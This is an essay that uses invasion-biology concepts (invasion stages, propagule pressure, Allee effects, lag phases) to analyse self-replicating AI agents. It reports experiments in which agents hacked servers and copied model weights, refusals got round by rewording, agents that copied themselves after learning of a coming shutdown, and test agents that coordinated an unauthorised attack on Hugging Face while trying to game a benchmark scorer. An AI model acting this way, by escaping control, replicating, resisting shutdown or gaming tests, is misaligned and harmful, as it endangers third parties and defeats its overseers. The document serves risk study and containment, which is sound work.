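# Invasion biology as a model for self-replicating AI agents

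## Biological invasions and self-replicating AI agents

A biological invasion begins when people move an organism outside its natural range and it survives, breeds and spreads there. People move some species deliberately, such as garden plants and cage birds, but they often do so by accident, as when ships carry marine animals across oceans in their ballast water. Most of these species never become invaders. Invasion biology, which has grown rapidly since the 1990s, studies why a few do and what effects they have. Some researchers now apply its ideas to AI agents, programs in which a language model plans and carries out tasks on a computer, because agents in recent experiments have set up working copies of themselves on other machines. An agent that did this outside anyone's control would raise much the same questions as a newly arrived insect, such as whether it will persist and whether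 anyone can still remove it.

### Alien, established and invasive species

An alien species is one that people have carried, on purpose or by accident, beyond its native range. It is established once its population in the new place sustains itself without further arrivals. Definitions of "invasive" vary. In *Taming the terminological tempest in invasion science* (2024), Soto, Balzani, Carneiro and 82 co-authors reserve the word for established populations that have recently spread, or are now spreading, rapidly. They treat impact as a separate matter that bears on management. The Convention on Biological Diversity, the main international treaty in this area, includes harm in its definition. According to *A conceptual classification scheme of invasion science* (2024), that definition covers species that spread beyond their natural range and also threaten biological diversity. United States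 federal policy, under Executive Order 13112, also includes harm.

Part of the dispute is over whether invasive species should be defined as harmful. The ecologist Daniel Simberloff defines them this way, which rules out in advance the possibility that an invasive species could do good. *Logical fallacies and invasion biology* (2018) makes this point and contrasts Simberloff's view with that of Chris Thomas, who argues that some invaders add to biodiversity, for example by hybridising with other species.

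It is also practical to keep spread and harm separate, because harm does not require a population. A single fox that reached Garden Island, off Western Australia, had an impact there without founding a population. Similarly, one AI agent could do serious damage without copying itself, and a thousand idle copies might do very little. The definition based on spread is therefore easier to apply to software, but biologists have no widely accepted threshold for "spread" and mostly treat it as something a species either does or does not do, according to *The spread of non‐native species* (2025).

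### The stages of an invasion and the barriers between them

For some decades, most plant ecologists described biological invasion as a series of barriers that a species has to cross, while most animal ecologists described it as a series of stages that a species passes through. *A proposed unified framework for biological invasions* (Blackburn, Pyšek and colleagues, 2011) merged the two into a sequence of four stages (transport, introduction, establishment and spread) with six barriers distributed among them. The scheme is now widely used, and the *invasion stages* glossary entry from IPBES, the intergovernmental body that assesses the state of biodiversity, repeats it almost unchanged.

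The harlequin ladybird, *Harmonia axyridis*, has crossed all these barriers in Britain, and Roy and Brown (2015), in *Ten years of invasion*, match its history to the framework step by step. The barrier to **transport** is geography. The Altai mountains confined the beetle at the edge of its Asian range until people began shipping it abroad to eat aphids. The barrier to **introduction** is captivity or cultivation, such as a fence, cage or greenhouse. Growers in continental Europe used the ladybird mainly in glasshouses, from which some individuals could have escaped, though much of the European population seems to descend from beetles that were already invasive in eastern North America. Stowaways bypass this barrier. Nobody deliberately released the harlequin in Britain. It flew over from the continent or travelled with goods, and was first reported in an Essex village in 2004.

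**Establishment** has two barriers, survival and reproduction. The harlequin survived its first British winter in 2004–2005, has bred in Britain since 2005, and usually completes two generations a year. A population can still dwindle even when individuals survive and reproduce, if deaths outnumber births over the long run. Blackburn and colleagues draw an arrow from reproduction back to survival to show that a population may need several rounds of both before it is viable.

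The barriers to **spread** are dispersal and the environment. A harlequin on a typical high-altitude flight covers about 18 kilometres, and cars, suitcases and crates of vegetables take it further. But the ladybird has to establish itself again in each new place, and conditions tend to become less like those at the point of arrival as it spreads. In Scotland, which is cooler and wetter, it breeds mainly in warm towns. Adults have reached Orkney on imported produce, but no one has recorded any young there.

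Blackburn and colleagues also assign letter codes, from A to E, to populations rather than species, because one species can be at different stages of invasion in different places. Budgerigars that escape from cages in Britain soon die (C0). A free-flying flock on Tresco, in the Isles of Scilly, bred between 1972 and 1975, but apparently only because people fed and sheltered it. It is therefore coded C2, meaning that it reproduced but was not self-sustaining. Black wattle, an Australian tree that now covers large parts of South Africa, is coded E.

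The scheme describes invasions but does not explain them. *Evolutionary dynamics of tree invasions* (2016) objects that it names no mechanism by which a species moves from one stage to the next. *Invasion strategies in round goby (Neogobius melanostomus)* (2018) objects that hardly any field monitoring has tested the sequence, and that establishment and spread are particularly hard to tell apart in real data. The scheme does offer one useful rule for research. Blackburn and colleagues insist that researchers who want to learn why some species pass a barrier must compare them with species that failed at that same barrier, not with failures in general.

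### Two kinds of replicating agent

An AI agent has two main parts, a language model and a harness. The model consists of its weights, the numbers that training produces, and anyone with a copy of them and suitable hardware can run it. The harness is ordinary software that turns the model's output into commands on a computer and feeds the results back, together with the agent's instructions and any notes it has saved. When an agent copies itself, what people can do about it afterwards depends heavily on which of these parts it copied.

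An agent that copies its own weights to a new machine can run there without needing anything from the old one, but the weights can be very large. One model tested in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) has weights of about 119 gigabytes and needs two high-end graphics processors to run. Other agents move only their instructions and memory, a comparatively small set of files, and call on a model hosted by a company. These agents are easier to move, but they depend on the company to keep running. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025) left proprietary models out of its tests for this reason, since if OpenAI switched off the server behind such an agent, the original and all its replicas would stop together. The agents depend on their host much as the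 Tresco budgerigars did, although the company may not know it is supporting them, and an agent able to switch between several hosts would be harder to cut off. In a related laboratory demonstration in 2024, Cohen, Bitton and Nassi showed that a hostile piece of text could spread itself between applications built on language models without any model copying itself.

A rogue AI population is a set of running agents that no person controls and that can add further agents to the set. This excludes copies that their owner can switch off, however many there are, and a single runaway process that cannot replicate. The definition applies regardless of how the agents got loose. The biological vocabulary fits less well here, because an alien species is by definition one that people carried, whereas an agent might move itself. However, Hoffmann and Courchamp (2016) argue that species that colonise new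 places unaided face the same barriers of survival, reproduction and dispersal as species that people introduce, so the distinction matters more for policy than for the mechanism.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, named this worry in November 2024 in *The Rogue Replication Threat Model*, which treats agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown as a distinct class of threat. To replicate, an agent has to obtain compute (processors and running time) and set up a working copy there, and the copies then have to do the same without human help. It is unclear how far this process could go. Some think it would be hard to stop rogue agents from stealing money but fairly easy to stop them from paying for compute. Others doubt that anyone could police the rental of powerful servers tightly enough.

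Developers have meanwhile given self-replication less weight in their own safety rules. Air and colleagues report that Anthropic's safety policy at first made autonomous replication a trigger for stronger safeguards, then reduced it to a checkpoint in 2024 and dropped it from the relevant thresholds in 2026. OpenAI moved it to a research category that no longer delays a release.

### What the replication tests have shown

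The UK AI Security Institute's *RepliBench* (Black et al., 2025) divides replication into four domains (obtaining resources, getting model weights out, deploying them on new compute, and persisting there) and covers them with 20 families of tasks. On 15 of the 20 families, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. The tasks cover nearly every stage of an invasion, but no agent had to carry out the whole sequence. Ten attempts is also a generous allowance, since an agent might get only one.

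Pan and colleagues, at Fudan University in Shanghai, tested the whole sequence but gave the agents the first step, access to a device. Under their strict definition of self-replication, a system must create, without human help, a separate running copy with the same functionality as itself, on a device it can already access. They put 32 models, nearly all of them openly downloadable, into the same harness and gave each one ten trials inside containers on a physical server. A trial succeeded only if both the copied model and the copied agent program were running and answered queries. Eleven of the 32 systems managed this at least once. Larger models did better, with success rising from 10% of trials for a model with 14 billion parameters to 70% for one with 123 billion. In the terms of the framework, these agents got past reproduction, but only in an environment they had already been let into.

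In an experiment by Air and colleagues at Palisade Research, each agent started on one machine and had to break into a second, through a weakness the researchers had planted there, before installing a working model on it. The Qwen models, whose weights are public, copied themselves. The Claude and GPT models could not copy themselves because they run on their developers' servers and have no access to their own weights, so the researchers had them install a Qwen model instead.

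| Agent | Weights it installed | Runs without refusal | Working replicas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | its own | 47 | 9 (19%) |
| Qwen3.5-35B | its own | 25 | 0 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | its own | 31 | 4 (13%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | its own | 48 | 16 (33%) |
| Claude Opus 4 | Qwen3.5-122B | 36 | 2 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Qwen3.5-122B | 37 | 6 (16%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3.5-122B | 36 | 29 (81%) |
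| GPT-5 | Qwen3.5-122B | 47 | 0 |
| GPT-5.1 | Qwen3.5-122B | 85 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.5-122B | 36 | 12 (33%) |

The success rate rose from 6% to 81% between two Claude models released nine months apart, in May 2025 and February 2026. None of those 31 successes counts as self-replication under Pan and colleagues' definition, because the offspring is a different model from the parent. Opus 4.6, which succeeds four times in five, also leaves behind a weaker agent, a Qwen model that succeeds about one time in five. The percentages exclude refusals, which were frequent for some models. GPT-5.4 refused in 46 of its 82 runs, and with those included it produced a replica in about 15% of attempts. Air and colleagues found that rewording the task could often get round the Qwen models' refusals, and fine-tuning can strip safety training from any open model, so refusal rates are a poor guide to what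 a determined person could make these systems do.

Blackburn and colleagues' rule about comparing like with like helps show where the models differed. All the Claude models were good at breaking in. Opus 4 gained full control of the target in all 36 of its runs but transferred the weights in only 8. Opus 4.6 transferred them in all 35 runs in which it had gained control. Nearly all the improvement therefore came after entry, in moving a very large file and getting a server to start. Qwen3.5-122B had its largest drop at a similar point, when the agent that had broken in handed over to a second agent that was to do the copying. It gained full control of the target in 30 of its 47 runs, but the second agent found the model files in only 12.

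The experiment that comes closest to spread used the small Qwen3.6-27B. The researchers rented four machines, in Canada, the United States, Finland and India, started the agent on the Canadian one with a single prompt, and did not intervene again. The agent broke into the American machine and installed a copy of itself there. That copy did the same to the Finnish machine, and the next copy to the Indian one. Each machine had a different weakness. The researchers stopped the chain there, after 2 hours and 41 minutes. This was a single demonstration, so it gives no success rate. Success rates come from a separate series with the larger Qwen3.5-122B, in which the researchers restarted each successful copy by hand against a new target. Working replicas appeared in 9% of runs at the second step and 6% at the third, again without refusals.

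Air and colleagues largely concede that their targets were easy to attack. Each had one easily exploited flaw, no defensive software, and login details stored where real web applications rarely keep them. The prompt also told the agent which machine to attack, and in the four-country chain the researchers had arranged in advance for each machine to find the next. They respond that other people's experiments already show hacking ability improving, and that their own contribution is to show what happens after a break-in. That seems a fair description of the paper, but the 81% success rate was still measured on machines set up to be easy to break into.

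The other objection is that the weights are large. Transferring 119 gigabytes takes more than two and a half hours on a 100-megabit connection, and the receiving machine needs enough disk space and suitable graphics processors, which few internet-facing servers have. The reply to this objection is stronger. Qwen3.6-27B outperformed the larger Qwen model and needs only a single data-centre processor, which rents for one or two dollars an hour. Capable models are shrinking while the number of suitable machines grows. A large transfer would not necessarily expose the agent either, since companies that work with AI routinely move files of this size. In some runs the agent downloaded the weights from Hugging Face, a public repository of open models, instead of sending them from its own machine, although nobody had suggested this.

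The evidence is mixed on whether an agent would copy itself without being asked. Pan and colleagues report cases in which an agent working on another task learned that it was about to be shut down and copied itself without instructions to do so. The AI Security Institute saw no spontaneous attempts in its evaluations up to 2025, even though the success rates it measured on replication tasks had risen from 5% to 60% in two years. Most recorded cases come from scenarios that researchers built to provoke the behaviour. Even if agents do not replicate spontaneously, a person could deliberately instruct one to do so and release it.

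Agents have got past the barriers of captivity, reproduction and dispersal, each under test conditions that removed some of the difficulty. To survive and establish a population, copies would have to keep running while people tried to remove them, and replace themselves at least as fast as they were lost. No agent in these experiments had to do that for even a day, and none of the studies reports a self-sustaining population outside a laboratory. Air and colleagues expect the main obstacle to such a population to be finding servers that have the right processors, are reachable from the internet, and are poorly secured enough for today's open models to break into, but they did not test whether an agent could find any.

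## Why most introductions fail

### The tens rule

In 1996, Mark Williamson and Alastair Fitter set out the best-known estimate of how often invasions succeed. According to their tens rule, about one in ten introduced species establishes itself and about one in ten established species becomes invasive, or about one in a hundred overall. They used "ten per cent" to mean anything from 5 to 20%, so the overall figure could be anywhere from 1 in 400 to 1 in 25.

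Vertebrates do much better than this. Jeschke and Strayer (2005), in *Invasion success of vertebrates in Europe and North America*, looked at all the freshwater fish, mammals and birds native to either continent. About half of the species that people had taken from one to the other established themselves, and about half of those spread, so about one in four introduced species did both. Mammals may do better still. In a later count by Jeschke, summarised in the blog post *Mammals better invaders than birds*, 79% of introduced mammals established themselves and 63% of those became invasive. Jeschke, Gómez Aparicio and colleagues (2012), in *Support for major hypotheses in invasion biology is uneven and declining*, checked six leading hypotheses against the published evidence and placed the tens rule among the three with weaker support.

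Some of the gap may come from poor records, because a species that arrives and dies out often goes unnoticed. Rodriguez-Cabal, Williamson and Simberloff (2012), in *Overestimation of establishment success of non-native birds in Hawaii and Britain*, argue that nobody can test the rule properly without data on these failures, and use bird records to show that omitting them inflates success rates. But to bring a success rate of 50% down to the 10% the rule predicts, there would have to be four unnoticed failures for every introduction on record. That is plausible for insects or seeds, but much less so for mammals that people released on purpose.

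The rule also counts species rather than releases, so it treats a species that fails nine times and establishes itself once as a success. *A comparison of success rates of introduced passeriform birds* describes a release of 35 pairs of starlings near Portland, Oregon, around 1890, which apparently failed. Because starlings now live throughout the United States, a count of species records them as a success and omits the Portland failure.

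### Propagule pressure

Biologists have had limited success in using traits to predict which species will invade. *Propagule pressure* (2006), a meta-analysis of 13 characteristics that might make a species invasive, found consistent results for only three. Propagule pressure, the ecologists' term for how many individuals people release and how many times they release them, is a more reliable guide.

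The simplest model gives each individual the same probability p of founding a lasting population, whatever happens to the others. A release of N individuals fails only if every one of them fails, so the chance of establishment is

1 − (1 − p)^N

If each founder independently has a 2% chance of starting a lasting population, ten founders will establish one 18% of the time and two hundred will do so 98% of the time. Most introductions could therefore fail because most are small, even where the species is well suited to the place.

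The model assumes that founders succeed or fail independently, which is often untrue. A hard winter can kill two hundred birds as easily as ten, so extra founders can add less than the formula predicts. They can also add more if founders help one another, as when an animal needs a mate and cannot start a population alone.

Cassey, Delean and colleagues (2018), in *Dissecting the null model for biological invasions*, pooled 56 studies and found a moderate positive relationship between propagule pressure and establishment, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.44. In the 11 experimental studies, which provide the clearest evidence, each tenfold increase in founders multiplied the odds of establishment (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by about 11. Most of the change came between 10 founders, where populations usually failed, and 100, where they usually survived. Cassey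 and colleagues conclude that border controls would have to reduce the number of individuals released to single figures before anyone could be fairly confident that a species would not establish itself.

Historical records of bird introductions also link larger releases to success, though two ecologists, Moulton and Cropper, have disputed this evidence. They argued that people may have released more birds where the early ones survived, so that success led to the large numbers. Blackburn, Cassey and colleagues (2020) reanalysed the same 832 introductions in *The relationship between propagule pressure and establishment success in alien bird populations*. In the group with the fewest founders, 64 of 227 introductions succeeded (28%), and success became more likely as numbers rose. They reply that earlier work found no consistent tendency for people to add birds where previous releases had succeeded,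 and that numbers still predict the outcome when all the birds were released at once. The experiments also count against the objection, because the researchers chose the numbers in advance.

But the effect is much weaker in the bird records than in the experiments. The slopes in the bird records imply that releasing ten times as many birds multiplied the odds of success by only about 1.4, or by about 2.6 after adjustment for the type of bird and the location. This is probably because people released many birds in places where no number of them could have survived, a major cause of failure according to the bird study. In the study's adjusted model, the number of founders explains about an eighth of the variation in outcomes, while the number of founders, type of bird and location together explain nearly half.

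### Allee effects

An Allee effect occurs when individuals do less well in a small population than in a larger one. In 1932 Allee and Bowen reported that goldfish in water containing colloidal silver survived longer in groups than alone. A small population still grows under a weak Allee effect, but under a strong one, a population below a threshold size has more deaths than births and shrinks towards extinction. Common causes are trouble finding mates, weaker group defence and inbreeding.

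The spongy moth is a European insect that strips the leaves from trees in North America. Females of the strain established there cannot fly and attract males by scent. Where moths are scarce, many females never mate, and small colonies ahead of the main front often die out without treatment.

*Propagule pressure and an invasion syndrome determine invasion success* plausibly suggests that Allee effects could explain why propagule pressure matters so much. Cassey and colleagues found an S-shaped curve when they plotted success against the logarithm of founder numbers, which looks like a threshold. But the formula for independent founders also gives an S shape on that scale, so the shape doesn't establish whether Allee effects are the cause.

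Which explanation is right matters in practice. If two hundred founders act independently in equally suitable places, they do equally well whether they arrive together or in twenty groups of ten. A strong Allee effect favours the single large release, because every small group might fall below the threshold. But if founders released together share the same bad luck, twenty small releases are safer, since a single storm cannot destroy them all.

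An AI agent does not need a mate, so one agent with its own weights and a suitable server could in principle start a population, as a single self-fertilising plant can. Any Allee effect among agents would have to come from some other advantage of larger numbers, most obviously cooperation.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing cooperated in an unauthorised attack on Hugging Face, which runs the public repository of open models. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work in isolation, on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must exploit a software flaw and retrieve a hidden string as proof. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), conducted with the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 of the agents communicated through an improvised message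 board. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of these 1,200 took part in the attack. Among the 533 agents that had already been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% took part.

Many of these agents were stuck on tasks that seemed unsolvable. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had never solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. Some were impossible, so the agents looked for a way to trick the automatic scorer. METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked. They had already worked out the hidden strings, but they believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. It did not, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

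METR thinks the group achieved several things that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have, even with a long time. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. But the agents also duplicated work and got in one another's way. They never found a general method of fooling the scorer in the period METR studied. METR could not tell how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction.

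The attack grew by drawing in agents that OpenAI had started and that were already running, including new batches launched on 10 and 11 July, not by replication. Early on 12 July a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including every central coordinator METR had identified, and METR does not know why. Activity against Hugging Face then fell sharply, and Hugging Face cut off the remaining access on 13 July. OpenAI's security monitoring did not raise the alarm until 19 July.

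The investigation was narrow. Three people spent six days on OpenAI's premises and relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts, though they describe the agents as often unreliable. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July. METR gives the formal start as 26 June, but almost everything it reviewed dates from 7 July or later. OpenAI says agents had been using an earlier message board since May.

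### A threshold for cooperating agents

The incident helped motivate a mathematical model by Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, which applies the strong Allee effect to AI. The model's population consists of active AI systems that can help add more. A new member may be a fresh copy on stolen computing power or an agent that was already running and has joined the group. By this definition, the message board gained members although no agent copied itself.

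They begin with agents that work alone. In each period of length τ, every one of the N agents makes its own attempt to add others. An attempt succeeds with probability q, and a success adds κ agents on average. Over the same period the population loses a fraction μ of its members, as people shut them down or their computing budgets run out. The population therefore changes at the rate

N(κq − μ)/τ

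The population grows if q is greater than μ/κ and shrinks if q is smaller. Its size doesn't affect this, because a thousand agents that fail to replace themselves decline at the same percentage rate as ten.

When the agents collaborate, the whole group makes one joint attempt per period. This succeeds with probability p(N), which depends on the size of the group, and a success adds κN agents. The rate of change becomes

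N[κp(N) − μ]/τ

The break-even success rate is still μ/κ, but a group below that rate can now reach it by growing, even if its individual agents don't improve.

To work out how p(N) rises, Crawley and Tanaka treat an attempt as a search through a branching tree of possible actions. They assume that searching a little deeper always solves the same fraction of the cases that remain unsolved, and that each further level multiplies the work by a constant. If the agents divide the search efficiently, the work they can do is proportional to their number. Together these assumptions give

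p(N) = 1 − (1 − p₀)(N/N₀)^(−β)

Here N₀ is the size of a group that someone has tested and p₀ is its success rate. The collaboration gain, β, measures how much the agents benefit from numbers: each doubling of the group multiplies its chance of failure by 2^(−β). Setting p(N) equal to the break-even rate gives the threshold population:

N₀ × [(1 − p₀)/(1 − μ/κ)]^(1/β)

In one example, a laboratory tests 16 agents, which succeed 10% of the time but need 20% to break even. With β = 0.035, each doubling of the number of agents cuts the chance of failure by only about 2.4%. The success rate rises to 12% with 32 agents, 18% with 256, and 20% with about 463. The laboratory would have seen a population that could not sustain itself, even though a group of more than about 463 of the same agents could grow. If β were twice as high, the break-even group size would fall to about 86.

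The threshold is just as sensitive to how fast defenders remove agents. If losses rise by a quarter, so that the group needs a 25% success rate to break even, the threshold under the formula rises from 463 to about 2,900. Modest improvements in detection could therefore raise the threshold substantially, but a small error in the estimated loss rate would also make the calculated threshold badly wrong.

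The equation also describes only the average outcome. Suppose that 500 agents lose a fifth of the group each period, and that a success adds one new agent for each existing one. Their joint attempt fails about four times in five, and a single failure leaves about 400 agents, which is below the threshold again. The average stays near 500 only because an occasional success raises the group to about 900. Most real populations just above the threshold would probably dwindle, for much the same reason that small groups of founders often die out in suitable habitats.

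Crawley and Tanaka assume that the rate of loss stays constant as the population grows, although larger groups are probably easier to notice. In early July, before the attack on Hugging Face, heavy agent activity caused an outage on the OpenAI system that hosted the earlier message board. The security team's repairs then wiped the board before the people leading the response understood what it was. Losses may also come all at once, as they did on 12 July, rather than at the steady rate in the model.

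A more doubtful assumption is that a successful attempt adds agents in proportion to the size of the group. This would be reasonable if one break-in gave access to enough computing power for every member to start new agents. But a break-in might instead yield a fixed number of servers, regardless of the group's size. If each success made room for 100 new agents and the other numbers in the example stayed the same, the population would on average settle at around 75, whatever its initial size. Crawley and Tanaka acknowledge that κ would have to vary with N if resources ran short. Shortage seems likely, since Air and colleagues expect finding suitable servers to be the main obstacle for today's open models.

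The threshold for population growth in the example also depends on how well agents collaborate. If effective work grows more slowly than the number of agents, the threshold rises to about 1,714 agents. If a shared bottleneck, such as a single coordinator, limits what the group can do, the threshold is about 550, but no population of any size grows when the collaboration gain is below about 0.026. If large groups hinder themselves, growth is possible only between about 761 and 2,610 agents.

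There is very little evidence on the real value of β. OpenAI has published results for groups of 1, 4 and 16 agents on SEC-Bench Pro, which tests whether agents can write working exploits for known flaws. Crawley and Tanaka fitted their curve to these results at five levels of reasoning effort and got values of β from 0.025 to 0.069. As β rises across that range, the threshold in their example falls from about 1,800 to about 90. They treat the fits only as a check that the model is not obviously wrong, because many other curves would pass through three points and writing an exploit is only one part of adding a working agent.

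Nobody has measured such a threshold in a real population of agents, and Crawley and Tanaka say their model does not establish whether current populations are near one. The model does show why tests on small groups may give false reassurance. OpenAI has run about 10,000 agents at once on a mathematical problem, but its published multi-agent cybersecurity results cover at most 16 agents.

The paper proposes ecological red teaming, in which developers would test progressively larger groups of agents in controlled environments and measure how success rates, additions and losses change. It also proposes population pacing, in which developers would keep the number of agents they deploy below the estimated threshold and estimate it again for each new model, since more capable agents need fewer companions to establish a growing population. The tests would be useful even if the search-tree formula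 were wrong, because they would measure p(N) directly. Pacing is harder to put into practice. The loss rate depends on how quickly people outside the laboratory find and shut down agents, which a sealed test cannot measure, and a limit on one company's deployments would not bind anyone running an open model.

### Repeated escapes of the same agent

The tens rule averages over many different species. Escaped AI agents might be near-identical copies, released repeatedly by the same kind of accident. Suppose an escaped agent has a 2% chance of founding a lasting population. If fifty escapes are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 64%. If the same unknown fact decides all fifty, that chance is only 2%, but if one succeeds, they all do. The failure rate per escape is 98% in both cases, so it isn't enough on its own to judge the risk from the next fifty.

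Repeated releases of one bird species tend to turn out alike. *A comparison of success rates of introduced passeriform birds* covers songbirds released in New Zealand, Australia and the United States. Only two species had mixed results within a single region, the rook in New Zealand and the starling in the United States. Something similar happened at OpenAI, where agents soon created new message boards after the repairs wiped the first one. METR found that two of the new boards appeared within about five hours of each other. Most of the activity came from copies of one internal research model, and many of these copies faced the same unsolvable tasks on the same flawed system.

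Even so, identical agents do not always behave the same way. Up to a tenth of the 533 agents did not join the attack, and the most successful Qwen model in the Palisade experiments copied itself in only a third of its runs. How similar the outcomes are probably depends on why agents fail. An agent that sometimes loses track of a long task will eventually succeed if it tries often enough. If agents fail because they cannot reach any server with the right processors, every attempt will fail until such servers become available, and then many attempts could succeed at about the same time.

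A hundred failed escapes by one model under the same conditions may therefore be little better evidence than a few. They are even weaker evidence about a different model, or about the same model after conditions have changed. Ecologists have a similar problem when one species or one island appears many times in their records, and the bird study dealt with it by accounting for family and location. Records of AI incidents would need to note the model, the harness and the environment for anyone to do the same.

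## Lag phases before rapid spread

A lag phase is the time between a species' arrival or establishment and its rapid spread. IPBES counts from arrival, but researchers often have to start from whatever date they can find, such as the first planting in a garden or the first specimen in a museum. They use the term for three different situations. A population may be growing at a constant rate but still be too small for anyone to notice. It may stay small until a change lets it grow. Or it may already be spreading, but the records don't show it. All three look the same to an observer, who sees years without apparent spread and then an outbreak.

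### Growth that nobody has noticed yet

Suppose ten animals reach an island, their number doubles every year, and people notice them once there are ten thousand. Reaching that number takes ten years, because ten doublings turn 10 into 10,240. The island seems free of the animals for a decade, although their growth rate is the same in the first year as in the tenth. Another decade at that rate would bring them to about ten million.

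If N founders double in every period T, and people notice them when they number D, the population stays hidden for

T × log₂(D/N)

If the islanders could detect the population at a thousand animals instead of ten thousand, they would discover it a little over three years earlier. If the population doubled every day, the same improvement would give them only about three extra days.

Ecologists disagree about whether the slow start of a population growing at a constant rate counts as a lag. *The Invasion Ecology of Sleeper Populations* (Spear, Walsh and colleagues, 2021) follows Crooks in calling it an "inherent lag", unlike a "prolonged lag", which ends only when conditions change. *Statistical issues with using herbarium data for the estimation of invasion lag-phases* (Hyndman, Mesgaran and Cousens) rejects the idea of an inherent lag because the growth rate never changes. Either way, such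 a population needs no trigger to spread rapidly, so stable conditions don't protect against it.

### How common real delays are

Some of the longest delays on record come from trees and shrubs in Berlin and Brandenburg. Kowarik (1995), in *Sind nichteinheimische Pflanzenarten ein Problem für den Naturschutz?* ("Are non-native plant species a problem for conservation?"), found that 184 alien woody species took 147 years on average to go from first planting to first spread. This average leaves out the many planted species that have never spread. It also includes time in cultivation, so it doesn't measure how long wild populations stayed small. Many species that began to spread did not go on to invade. Of 182 that had begun to spread in Berlin by 1990, 29 had died out there and another 97 had not established themselves.

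To detect a shift from slow to rapid spread in the wild, researchers mostly use herbaria, which are collections of dried and dated plant specimens. Aikio, Duncan and Hulme (2010), in *Lag-phases in alien plant invasions*, took the running total of specimens for each of 105 weeds in New Zealand, adjusted it for changes in collecting effort, and fitted a slow phase followed by a fast one. Nearly all the weeds had a lag, averaging about 20 to 30 years. According to a summary on Enviweb, the lags may be shorter than in Germany because most of these weeds are not woody and many introductions date only from the past 150 years. Larkin (2012) applied the same method to 257 sets of records from the American Midwest and found lags in 77%.

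Hyndman and colleagues argue that the method finds too many lags. Each running total contains all the earlier ones, so errors carry over from year to year and the results look more certain than they are. When they reanalysed both datasets using annual specimen counts, the share with a significant lag fell from at least 95% to 28% in New Zealand and from 77% to 40% in the Midwest. They may still have missed short lags, because many of the records are sparse.

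The apparent length of a lag depends heavily on how thoroughly people collected specimens. The specimen record for the grass *Holcus lanatus* on New Zealand's South Island has a gap of more than sixty years. If those years count as true zeros, the grass had a lag of 92 years, and if they count as missing data, it had none. The seaside plant *Cakile maritima* had an apparent lag of 52 years in Australia, but specimens from three states suggest that it was already moving along the south coast during that time. Poor records can also make a lag look too short. The first South African specimen of the grass *Nassella trichotoma* dates from 1952, although farmers had known the plant since before 1930.

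Robeck, Essl and colleagues (2024), in *Invading plants remain undetected in a lag phase*, applied the yearly method to 5,711 records, each for one species in one region, from nine regions of the world. They found lags in 35% of the records. The lags averaged 40 years, and the longest was 320 years, for the sycamore in Britain. Real delays therefore seem to be common but not typical, although changes in collecting could still account for some of them. Among 1,292 species established in more than one region, 12% had a lag in every region, 30% in none, and 58% in only some. For most species, then, a slow start in one region is a weak predictor of what will happen in another.

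### What ends a real delay

An Allee effect, or the time it takes to adapt to a new place, may hold a population back. The population may also lack another species it needs to reproduce. Three species of alien fig tree grew in Florida for decades without reproducing, because the native wasps did not pollinate them. They spread after the wasps that pollinate them in their native range also arrived in Florida. Changes in land use can also end a lag. On Santa Cruz Island, off California, fennel remained scarce for over a century while livestock grazed there, and took over large areas once people removed the animals. Kowarik suggests that many of Berlin's garden trees first spread after the Second World War because bombing had left open ground with few competitors, and that a warming climate helped others.

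Climate may also cause a lag when a plant first lands somewhere barely suitable and takes off only after its seeds reach a better place. Robeck and colleagues compared the climates in which collectors found 553 species during and after the lag. The difference was significant for 81% of them, and the later sites were usually cooler. When the researchers split the records of species without a lag in two, the differences were smaller. But the shift tended to be smaller where there were more early specimens, so part of it may only reflect how few plants people collected at first.

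The spiny water flea in Lake Mendota, Wisconsin, is an unusually well-documented case. In September 2009, students on a class trip pulled up a net full of this small non-native crustacean, which nobody had reported there before. Scientists had sampled the lake's plankton every two weeks outside winter since 1976. Walsh, Munoz and Vander Zanden (2016), in *Outbreak of an undetected invasive species triggered by a climate anomaly*, searched stored samples and found two of the animals in one from October 2008. A core of mud from the lake bed contained their tail spines in layers going back to about 1994, give or take five years, so as many as 200 rounds of sampling had missed them.

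The water flea does badly above 25 °C, and Lake Mendota usually gets warmer than that in summer. July 2009 was the area's coldest since at least 1895, and the surface never passed 25 °C. The lake bottom had also warmed early that spring, so eggs hatched sooner. In Walsh and colleagues' population model, these conditions let the animals keep breeding through the summer, and the store of resting eggs in the mud grew by more than 1,300% in a year. The next three summers were hot, but the population stayed large because the eggs replenished it. In the model, bringing the population back below what the nets could detect would have taken three or four very warm years in a row.

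The explanation has gaps. The surface had also stayed below 25 °C in four earlier years without an outbreak, possibly because the eggs hatched more than a month later in those years. The model also predicts large numbers in early summer that nobody observed. Walsh and colleagues cannot rule out that animals kept arriving from Lake Michigan or from undiscovered populations nearby. The spines are good evidence that the species was present long before 2009, but the claim that the cool summer triggered the outbreak depends more on the model.

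Spear and colleagues use the term "sleeper population" for an established population that stays small, with little or no noticeable effect, but can become invasive if its environment changes. People can easily mistake its outbreaks for new arrivals. In California, officials repeatedly detected fruit flies and restricted shipping, assuming that the flies kept coming from abroad. Each emergency campaign reduced the flies to undetectable levels, but each time they reappeared. Later analysis of where and when they turned up suggested that they had been living in California all along, in which case the shipping rules could not have solved the problem.

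### Invasion debt

If species take decades to establish themselves in the wild, some invasions in the coming decades will come from plants already in gardens. Ecologists call this backlog an invasion debt. It grows when people introduce species faster than earlier arrivals establish themselves or die out, and it remains even if introductions stop.

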